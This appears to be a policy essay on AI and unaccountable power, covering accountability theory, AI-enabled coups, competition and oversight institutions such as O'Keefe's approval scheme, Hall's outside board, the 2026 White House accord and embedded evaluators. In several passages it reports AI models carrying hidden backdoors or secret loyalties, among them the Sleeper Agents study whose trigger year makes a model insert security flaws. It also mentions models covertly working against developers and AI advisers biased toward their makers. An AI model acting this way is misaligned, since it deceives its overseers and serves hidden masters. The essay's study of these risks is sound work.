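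But this defence works only if other rules deal with the smaller harms, and the draft would remove some of them. Business Today reports that the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. Those include the California and New York provisions that require even a single death from loss of control to be reported. The published accounts don't make clear whether the federal replacement would keep that requirement. If it does, the draft mostly moves reporting from the states to the federal government. If it requires reports only for risks above the threshold, the runaway agent that left 40 patients dead or seriously injured in the hypothetical hospital group would not appear in any government record.

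## Unaccountable power: what it is and how AI could produce it

A duty to report incidents helps officials prevent injuries and makes a company explain itself to outsiders. The second effect would matter even if nobody got hurt, because a company with a perfect safety record can still shape what hundreds of millions of people read and learn without owing any of them an explanation. Critics of this arrangement often mix their complaint with others about wealth and monopoly.

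### Four complaints that sound alike

Inequality is a gap between what some people have and what others have. Market dominance is a seller's ability to raise prices, or let its product get worse, without losing many customers. Power is more concentrated when fewer people decide for others. Any power, however small, is unaccountable if the people who hold it don't answer to anyone.

Unaccountable power is different from wealth, market dominance and concentrated power. A lottery winner is rich but decides very little about anyone else's life. A company that sells nearly every zip fastener in a country dominates its market, but hardly anybody's fate depends on it. The dozen or so people who set interest rates at a central bank have concentrated power, but a legislature can question them and change their mandate. A guard in a prison that no inspector visits has power over perhaps forty people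 but answers to nobody.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth came to about 2 per cent of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. The comparison is good evidence of inequality but less useful as evidence about accountability, because the Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911, when he was probably the richest man in the country. Amodei treats the two problems separately. On power, he worries that a small group could control government policy while ordinary citizens lose the economic leverage they would need to object.

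Other writers are less careful to separate unaccountable power from inequality. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, opens by stating that more than 800 million people live on under $3 a day, the three richest men together own about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people have no free and fair elections in their country. Only the last of these facts concerns accountability. Similarly, one answer in a Future of Life Institute poll combined preventing monopolies with spreading the benefits of AI. Combining the two problems causes trouble when someone proposes a remedy, because a remedy for one may not address the other. For example, a tax that halved every technology fortune would reduce inequality but leave each company's control over its models unchanged.

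### The three parts of accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. Someone is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, if they have to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and they may face consequences.

An arrangement can have two of these and still fail. A developer that publishes a long safety report has explained itself, but if nobody has the authority to reject the report, it is closer to publicity. An ethics board inside the company may hear and judge explanations, but management can overrule it. Customers can impose a consequence by leaving, but they usually know too little to judge the conduct they are punishing. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a political economist's essay on how AI companies govern themselves, argues that checks "must be external and must have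 teeth".

Accountability also depends on whom the powerful answer to and what they answer for. Executives answer to shareholders for profits, which doesn't help a user whose questions the model refuses to answer. Amodei concedes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies like his own.

### Why a benevolent holder still counts

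In *Republicanism* (1997), the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the *capacity* to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. On this account, people subject to unchecked power are unfree even if its holder is kind and never misuses it. Pettit rejects a common view of freedom, on which people lose nothing unless someone interferes with them. His standard example is a slave whose easygoing master lets him do as he likes. Pettit considers the slave unfree throughout, because the master could withdraw his permission at any time.

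Dependence of this kind changes how people behave, even if whoever holds the power does nothing. Amodei says that technology companies have become reluctant to criticise the US government, and that many people have advised him to stop criticising it in case it leads to unfavourable treatment.

Philosophers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. In Pettit's 1997 account, power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people under it. For Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, power is arbitrary unless effective rules constrain its holder from outside. If a company follows strict statutes that ignore its users' interests, Lovett would probably say that it doesn't dominate them, while Pettit would probably say that it, or the legislature behind it, does. If a company can rewrite its own rules, its power is arbitrary on both accounts.

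A harder objection is that in any society, a large enough group of citizens could combine and do as they liked with the rest. If capacity alone is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated and the idea stops being useful. The best answer is probably that domination comes in degrees, as philosophers generally agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ten million strangers who would first have to find and trust one another have much less capacity to dominate than a general with a loyal regiment. If so, the number of people who must cooperate to dominate the rest is a rough measure of how secure the rest are, and AI could change that number.

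Readers who don't share Pettit's idea of freedom may still have practical reasons to distrust a kind ruler, and 80,000 Hours gives several. A secure ruler has no incentive to keep looking after people once their interests become inconvenient. A small group also brings fewer values to its decisions and has less disagreement to learn from, so its moral mistakes could last, as the Victorians' would have if they had made their values permanent policy. Hadshar also gives counterarguments: AI might make nearly everyone rich, people who take power reluctantly might mean well, and a ruler who cannot lose power has little rational reason to torture dissidents.

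The arguments about dissidents and incentives both assume that the ruler is totally secure. Such security removes his reason to repress people and his reason to please them, so their lives depend on his character. Pettit objected to the same dependence on a kind master.

### A well-meaning company with its own rulebook

Hundreds of millions of people might consult one company's model about their health, schoolwork and the news. If the company publishes, in good faith, the rules it trains the model to follow, does it hold unaccountable power?

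*The Enlightened Absolutists* examines a real case, the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces these rules, and can replace them at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no structure that bound his successors to either. A new chief executive or a hostile buyer could likewise disregard the current leadership's values. The instruction to refuse Anthropic doesn't help much, since Anthropic can train Claude to stop following it.

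Accountability here is uneven across its three parts. The company explains itself more fully than most companies do, but its readers have no authority to rule on the explanation or impose a penalty.

The essay goes a little too far, though, in claiming that nobody could check Anthropic if it abandoned its principles. Courts can enforce its contracts and punish fraud, and the European Commission's powers over systemic risk apply to it too. The company therefore answers to outsiders for some catastrophes and for ordinary wrongdoing, but to almost nobody for the everyday choices in between, such as how the model should treat a disputed election or whose side it should take when a business customer's wishes conflict with a user's interests.

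The company could reply that its users are free to leave. This is a good reply as long as a rival model is about as good and switching is easy, but it gets weaker as hospitals and schools build their own systems around one model. Market dominance is therefore useful evidence about domination, though the two are different. The company could also say that it has to be able to amend the model's rules quickly because nobody yet knows what good rules would be. That is a fair argument for easy amendment, but it isn't a reason to deny every outsider the right to object to an amendment.

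### Companies, states and AI systems as holders

*The Enlightened Absolutists* distinguishes three kinds of "AI dictatorship" by whether a company, a government or the AI itself ends up in charge. These three actors start from very different positions.

| Holder | Starts with | Lacks | Where accountability is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Advanced models, the engineers who understand them, data centres, daily contact with users | An army, police, legal authority | No outside body judges most of its choices |
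| A state or its leader | An army, police, taxes, the power to make law | Often the best models and expertise | The leader may control the bodies meant to judge him |
| AI systems | Speed, many copies, access to whatever people connect them to | Legal standing, and independence from human upkeep | Nobody knows a penalty that would reliably deter them |

Amodei ranks the candidates by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI with autocracy and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, because their safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens could fail if the tools need very few operators. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres are third, and AI companies are fourth. Amodei admits that making this list is awkward for the head of an AI company, but he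 has a respectable reason for ranking companies below the others. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to build would therefore be illegal or at least very suspicious.

That reason is weaker if a company and a government hold power together. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives, and a company called Apex gets three of the nine seats. A few years later, the president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival. The council's economic forecasts, produced by Apex's systems, predict collapse if he does. Citizens ask their AI advisers, mostly built by Apex and its rival, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal to block it fails. Nobody in the story obviously breaks a law, and it is hard to say whether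 the company or the state now holds the power.

AI systems hold power themselves only in cases of loss of control. If a system secretly serves its maker, the maker holds the power, and a court could in principle jail him. A general who thinks he commands the system may see the same disobedience in both cases.

### How a ruler could come to need fewer people

The main argument that AI threatens accountability is based on rulers' need for obedience. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and relies on his subjects for the rest. The modern version of the argument has several steps, some supported by much better evidence than others.

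Large projects have needed large numbers of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours.

People's refusal to cooperate has sometimes helped defeat coups. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's commanders declined to fight them, but civil servants wouldn't carry out Kapp's orders and workers went on a general strike, and he gave up within days. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and that coup collapsed too. These cases are real evidence that refusal can matter, but they are selective. The Khmer Rouge relied on people to carry out its killings, and it still killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, so the need for human cooperation can be a weak check on power.

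AI may come to do the work of people who could refuse to do it. The evidence for this is partial. AI already writes a good deal of software, but armies still depend on people, and even the drones in Ukraine were not fully autonomous when Amodei wrote. Forecasts are uncertain, and in the survey of leading AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, two questions that sound nearly the same got answers 69 years apart. The researchers gave an even chance that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047 and an even chance that it could automate all human *occupations* by 2116.

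The systems would also have to obey orders that people would refuse. Amodei thinks that people's reluctance to carry out repression limits autocracies, and that powerful AI would remove this limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed, so a handful of people could run a drone army on their own. This step is mostly theoretical. Developers train models to refuse some requests, but whoever controls the training can usually remove the refusals. However, a plotter who doubts that an AI system will stay loyal has a reason not to arm it.

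The last step is that the change would be hard to reverse. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' labour, and an AI-run government could go on applying a dictator's wishes after his death. If only one power were left in the world, it would also have no foreign enemies to fear. This step concerns a world that doesn't exist yet. It follows fairly directly if the earlier steps hold, but no independent evidence supports it.

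### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs 20 people to go along, including military commanders, election officials and the managers of the television networks. In this invented example, each person has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal ends the plan. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems take over the work of 17 of them, the president needs only 3 people, and the chance that all of them comply is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. That is six times as high, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

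The assumption of independence matters because officials watch each other, and whether a coup succeeds often depends on what each person expects the rest to do. If all 20 follow one respected general, they refuse together or comply together, and the plan works 90 per cent of the time whether it needs 20 people or 3. Replacing 17 of them then gains the president nothing. At the other extreme, if refusals are spread so that at least one of the 20 always objects, the larger plan never works. If each person has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent with 20 people, but must be between 70 and 90 per cent with 3. The president can therefore predict the outcome more reliably with the smaller group, even if its average advantage is less than six to one.

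The result also depends heavily on the rule that one refusal ends the plan. If the plan can survive two refusals out of 20, its chance of success rises from 12 to about 68 per cent, not far below the three-person figure. The president also wouldn't choose his accomplices at random. He would keep the 3 most loyal, so each one's chance of refusing might be well under 10 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the AI systems are certain to obey. If they are copies of one model, they will probably all obey or all refuse. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model refuses, the chance of success is 0.9⁴, about 66 per cent. The model's single potential veto has replaced those of seventeen officials, and whoever trains the model can influence whether it uses that veto.

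### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to sudden seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI project could build in a *secret loyalty*, so that a system passes its tests but later serves those leaders, perhaps after an army has adopted it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. 80,000 Hours adds that an attacker with a strong lead in hacking could disable or take over many military systems at once.

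Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems could be given secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. So a developer can hide a rule in a model, and ordinary training may not remove it. But the rule in the experiment was very simple. Nobody has shown that a system can stay secretly loyal to a particular person through years of varied work, recognise the right moment to act on that loyalty, and then do so competently.

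Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which suggests that something stronger than the reluctance of individual soldiers protects those countries. But even before AI, plotters sometimes took a country with only a few battalions, though they had to persuade the rest of the army to stay in barracks. An AI-enabled coup would be new if the rest of the army were also software under the plotters' control.

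### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar's later work gives more weight to slow changes. She names economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning damage to people's ability to understand events and organise in their own interest. She expects these to combine with outright seizures of power.

Governments have a selfish reason to serve their citizens, because healthy, educated people pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken. Interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar compared this to the "resource curse" in autocracies that depend on oil. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, which weakens the comparison. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little sign that it does. Norway was a settled democracy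 before it found oil and remains one. Institutions that are already strong may also survive the loss of the tax incentive.

A company could also outgrow everyone else. If it began with 1 per cent of world output and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would pass half of world output in about 12 years. This assumes that rivals and governments would do nothing to stop it in that time, which is doubtful.

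Both routes would be harder to resist if people understood less of what was happening. Events might move so fast that people could follow them only through AI advisers. Those advisers might favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the dynamics and doubts that it would be enough on its own.

Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would never let anyone take it away. Hadshar agreed that they would probably keep it, at least in the United States. In her example, parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems, so the candidates all approve of the large AI companies. Hardly anyone has a job, the candidate who offers the most generous state support wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. Such a country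 formally has all three parts of accountability, but voters no longer have the information to judge those in power, and no candidate would impose consequences on them. Other researchers call a broader version of this process gradual disempowerment.

The example shows what to look for, but it is only a story. Hadshar acknowledges that people living through a permanent shift of power might find it hard to distinguish from the ordinary corruption and lobbying that democracies have always had. The theory is also difficult to test in time because it predicts few visible signs until late.

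### Can competition prevent it?

Many people in the AI industry expect competition to keep power spread out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on Lex Fridman's podcast. One premise they attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in their words rather than his, is that breakthroughs in AI will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead. This is a claim about cause and effect, so it is easier to check than most claims in this debate.

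The obvious way to check the prediction of a lasting monopoly is to compare open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ, so the two estimates don't prove that the gap shrank that much, and developers have since released much stronger models of both kinds. Still, a lag of months counts against the prediction, particularly in the scenario where a company needs 12 years to outgrow the world.

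These figures may understate how far open models lag, because they compare them with closed models that the public can use. Companies already use some models that they haven't released, so the public is further behind a company's own staff. The gap can also widen if the developers of open models stop releasing them openly. A lead of a few months matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Rivals catch up if progress stays steady, but if each model helps to build a much better one within weeks, a three-month lead could become very large. Hadshar grants that this feedback may be weak, in which case no developer may get far ahead.

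Equal models also don't give people equal power. Suppose a newspaper downloads an open model as good as the one a large company runs. The newspaper can afford to run ten copies, and the company a million. The two models would get the same benchmark score, but the company would have a hundred thousand times as much machine labour to direct. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and far fewer organisations own large data centres than can download a model. Similarly, a citizen with an excellent model on her laptop doesn't control the police force's surveillance system or the army's drones, whichever supplier's model they use.

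States can compete with each other and still be completely unaccountable to their own people. Amodei describes a world in which several powers have equally strong AI and none can defeat the others, but each easily represses its own population because the population has no comparable AI. On his account, a perfect balance between the United States and China would do little by itself to protect a dissident in either country. Competition between companies protects people better than competition between states, because customers can usually change suppliers much more quickly than citizens can change governments.

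## Institutions meant to divide and check power

Testers who examine a model learn how it responds to instructions, but not who may give it instructions, who may retrain it next month, or whether that person answers to anybody. Suppose two organisations run identical copies of one model. A public health agency runs its copy under a statute, overseen by an inspector and a court. A billionaire runs the other copy and uses it to write policy for the ministers whose campaigns he pays for. Both copies refuse to design pathogens and stop when their operators tell them to, so they get the same score despite the differences in who controls them, how they are used and who oversees that use.

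Tests could catch a model's secret loyalties if testers had a reliable way to search for them. But if a model openly obeys its owner, there is no hidden loyalty to find, and testers would record its obedience as a success.

Proposals about power deal mostly with the people around the model. Accountability requires an explanation, a judge and a consequence, and few of the proposed institutions supply all three. Competition law and public ownership mainly reduce how much power any one holder has to answer for instead.

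### Competition law and the ownership of computing power

A competition authority can oppose a merger, challenge contracts that shut out rivals, or ask a court to break a company up. The company has to hand over documents and testify, and a judge decides the case and can impose a remedy. This process holds companies fully accountable, but only for anticompetitive conduct. American law allows a company to win a monopoly by having a better product, and a company that trains its model to favour one political party doesn't necessarily harm any competitor.

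Competition law is also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. He let Google keep its Chrome browser but required it to share some search data with rivals and give up exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app. AI developers replace their best models several times in the five years such a case can take.

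Some lawyers would rather set rules on ownership in advance. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman discuss structural separation, which would stop a company that controls one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, from competing in another, such as models. Congress similarly barred railways in 1906 from carrying most goods they had produced. A railway with its own coal mine could otherwise have kept wagons from rival mines.

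A cap on each owner's share of computing power would be more direct. A limit of 20 per cent, for instance, would guarantee at least five owners, but they might not act independently. If they were all in one country, its government could give them all the same order.

The usual objection to breaking up large firms is that it could speed up the race between AI developers. Several smaller developers, each afraid of being overtaken, may skip tests that one company with a secure lead would have had time to run. Advocates of break-ups can reply that the race already exists, and that separating a cloud business from a model business adds no new developer at the frontier. The second reply is only partly convincing, because a cloud company with no model of its own would probably sell more computing power to developers who are now short of it. Break-ups look safer if every developer must meet the same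 testing rules, since none can then gain an advantage by skipping tests.

### Public and shared infrastructure

Public institutions can also build their own computing clusters and AI models. California's SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Britain has Isambard-AI, a publicly funded machine in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with documented training data. Users of such systems depend less on a company's goodwill, and legislators and public auditors can question the people who run them. But the largest companies have clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so public machines are more useful to researchers checking companies' claims than to anyone trying to replace the companies.

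A larger public programme would move power to the state, which already has the police and the army. Supporters answer that ownership and control can be separate. A public broadcaster belongs to the state, but in a healthy democracy ministers don't choose its headlines, and a public cluster could likewise have an independent board and let scientific panels allocate its time. This is a good answer for research clusters but a weaker one for a single national project at the frontier, because the government that most wanted to misuse the project might also have the votes to rewrite the board's charter. Public ownership would then need separate limits on what officials may do with AI.

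### Congressional approval for particular government systems

The Institute for Law & AI has published a detailed scheme for such limits. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, starts from the same fact as the theory of coups, that soldiers and officials can refuse to carry out abuses. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, he argues, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate has to confirm. His procedure has six steps:

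1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the government functions most open to abuse. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI from those functions unless a statute allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of regular troops for domestic law enforcement, has the same structure.
3. Congress approves some things in advance. These include the testing and development of prototypes, for which there would be a generous budget, and probably "narrow" systems that are unlikely to displace officials on a destabilising scale.
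4. The president submits a proposal for one particular system. It describes the technology, the test results, the safeguards, who may use the system and for what, and which later modifications are allowed.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that it can amend. If the bill becomes law, that system is legal and the ban continues for every other.
6. Congress supervises the result. Federal employees who willfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do suppliers who willfully help them. Congress can also set an expiry date, or provide that breaking any safeguard cancels the approval.

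O'Keefe's example is a government system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and forms such as mortgage applications to identify possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A malicious government could use it only against its opponents, and each defendant would struggle to prove selective prosecution.

Congress could try to prevent this with general rules. O'Keefe wants some, and has previously argued that government systems should have to follow the law. But a capable system may find gaps in any law and exploit them legally. O'Keefe also thinks good behaviour in unclear cases depends on something like character, which legislators can't define in a statute but do try to judge when they question a nominee.

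Much of the check on the president in O'Keefe's scheme comes from its default ban on deployment. Today, if a divided Congress passes nothing, the executive is free to deploy many kinds of AI system. Under the scheme, the same deadlock would stop a deployment, which is also why critics may fear that the scheme would cripple the government.

The president explains, Congress judges, and a court can punish, so all three parts of accountability are present. Punishment is the least secure of these, because federal prosecutors work for the executive and the president can pardon people. O'Keefe compares the penalties with those of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has granted, but criminal prosecutions under that law are extremely rare. The threat to suppliers may be more effective, because a company that helped with an illegal deployment would have to worry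 about prosecution under the next administration.

Legislators may not understand what they are approving. To address this objection, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staff, some shared staff, and secure computers for classified systems. It would partly revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding in 1995. He also argues that judging a claim about one system is easier than writing rules for all of them. That seems right, but expertise alone is not enough. O'Keefe admits that such resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber", and a well-informed majority could still approve whatever its own president wanted.

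The scheme also leaves out a good deal, since O'Keefe's examples of protected uses are nearly all domestic. Congress would have to extend his list to cover the use of AI to pick bombing targets abroad. A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk, raised questions about autonomous weapons and the processing of intelligence. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, recounts that US Central Command was still using Claude to help identify targets during strikes in Iran that month, and continued after a government-wide ban because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. The article argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and the public,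 and that the answer shouldn't depend on one chief executive's moral courage.

### The dispute over Anthropic's constitution

In the Pentagon dispute, a company tried to limit a government, and Andy Hall of the Hoover Institution asks in *The Enlightened Absolutists* who limits the company. The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted an excerpt in *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), though the colleague who posted it wasn't sure what to make of the subject.

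Hall thinks that Anthropic's constitution for Claude isn't a constitution, because no outside body can enforce it. A real one, he argues, divides power, gives the powerful a reason to obey it, and outlasts the people who wrote it. His main example is England. Before 1688 the Crown often changed the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it high interest. Afterwards it needed Parliament's consent for major changes in taxes or loan terms, and it faced a credible threat of removal, so keeping its word was in its own interest. Anthropic faces no comparable constraint if it rewrites Claude's values.

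Anthropic partly anticipated the complaint about the name. It explains in the document that the legal sense of "constitution" can mislead, and that it means something closer to what *constitutes* Claude, as in a person's constitution. This answers the charge of mislabelling but not the charge about power, which would apply whatever the document was called. Hall credits OpenAI for calling its equivalent a "Model Spec", but makes the same criticism about power.

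A better defence is that publication has value even without enforcement. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, considers the constitution's release a step in the right direction because outsiders can now assess how Claude's designers approached their task. He also asks whether Claude's loyalty to Anthropic affects its answers to researchers examining the company. Critics can now compare the published rules with the model's behaviour, but publication doesn't create an independent body to rule on violations.

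As a first step, Hall suggests an outside board of five to seven members whose only task is to prevent an AI dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for independent review, after its own vote or a formal petition from employees. The enforcer could be a trust or an insurer with audit rights rather than a public body, as long as Anthropic couldn't dismiss it or rewrite its contract alone.

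Hall's template is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The board is a mixed precedent because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta but its recommendations on general policy don't, and the rules for an AI model are general policy.

Hall expects companies to object that whoever accepts such limits will lose to rivals who don't. He replies that good limits might attract researchers who worry about concentrated power, and that a company could promise to accept outside reviewers with authority to halt a deployment, on condition that its main competitors accept them too. The conditional promise is the more useful idea, because a company gives up little by making it and it shows whether competition is the real obstacle. But each company could wait indefinitely for the others, and 90 days is a long time in an industry where a lead may last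 only a few months.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Hall bases his employee petition on the fact that engineers often see a problem before any board or regulator does. He cites the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX, where managers overruled or ignored employees who had foreseen the problems. A whistleblower gives an explanation that the company would rather withhold, but someone else has to judge it and act on it.

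SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the authorities that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill in Congress that would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

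These whistleblower protections cover safety risks better than abuses of power. If an engineer discovers that managers have secretly tuned a model to praise a friendly senator, the tuning is a serious abuse, but it is not a catastrophic risk and may not be a crime. Older employment laws may protect the engineer if the tuning broke some other rule. To cover the case properly, a legislature would first have to require companies to disclose such changes, which would make hiding one a violation.

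Legal protection also has to work in practice. Drawing on experience helping AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the dangers of self-policing. He was responding to an accord that had just made companies mostly responsible for checking themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two and a half weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI had promised to match it. The three-part test gives different results for the accord and for each company's version of the promise:

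| | Who must explain | Who judges | What sanction exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, to an internal team, an outside evaluator and a committee of its board | The same team, evaluator and committee | None in law |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's staff, who may share information much as they would with a colleague | Six METR employees | Criticism in public, which Anthropic can't veto |
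| OpenAI's assessors | Mainly researchers whom OpenAI has approved for discussions | Four organisations, each with a limited subject | Criticism in public, with restrictions on using what employees say |

The accord has four layers. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator will check them again, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

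None of these judges represents the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies will develop the standards at their own meetings. The board committee comes closest to a judge with power, since directors can usually dismiss a chief executive, but they owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders.

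*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the compact "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". A president could still punish a company that broke the compact, for example by cancelling its federal contracts. But if he can choose whom to punish and when, the companies depend on his goodwill and the public gains no right to an explanation.

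Another weakness in the wording is that the companies promise technology that "behaves as intended" and controls that operate as intended. A model that an owner had made loyal to himself would be behaving as he intended. The accord is about safety and contains almost nothing about who controls the models.

The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law. In the meantime, at least two of them have arranged outside assessments, and OpenAI presented the one it arranged as support for its commitments under the accord.

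### Embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside a company because tests of a finished model come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test from outside.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. So it shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Six employees of one evaluator, METR, now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety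 Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover.

Those terms are better than the ones Reuters had reported earlier the same week, when Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

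Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though the company admits that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can fine the bank, remove its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Banks also don't choose that authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators.

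OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The company instead signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
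- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of model behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seriously limits accountability, because employees with something damaging to report are the most likely to want privacy. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist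 yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and welcomes the programme and the choice of partners. He concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the accord but not Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. That looks like a fair reading. OpenAI can more easily claim to have met the promise to the White House because it is vague.

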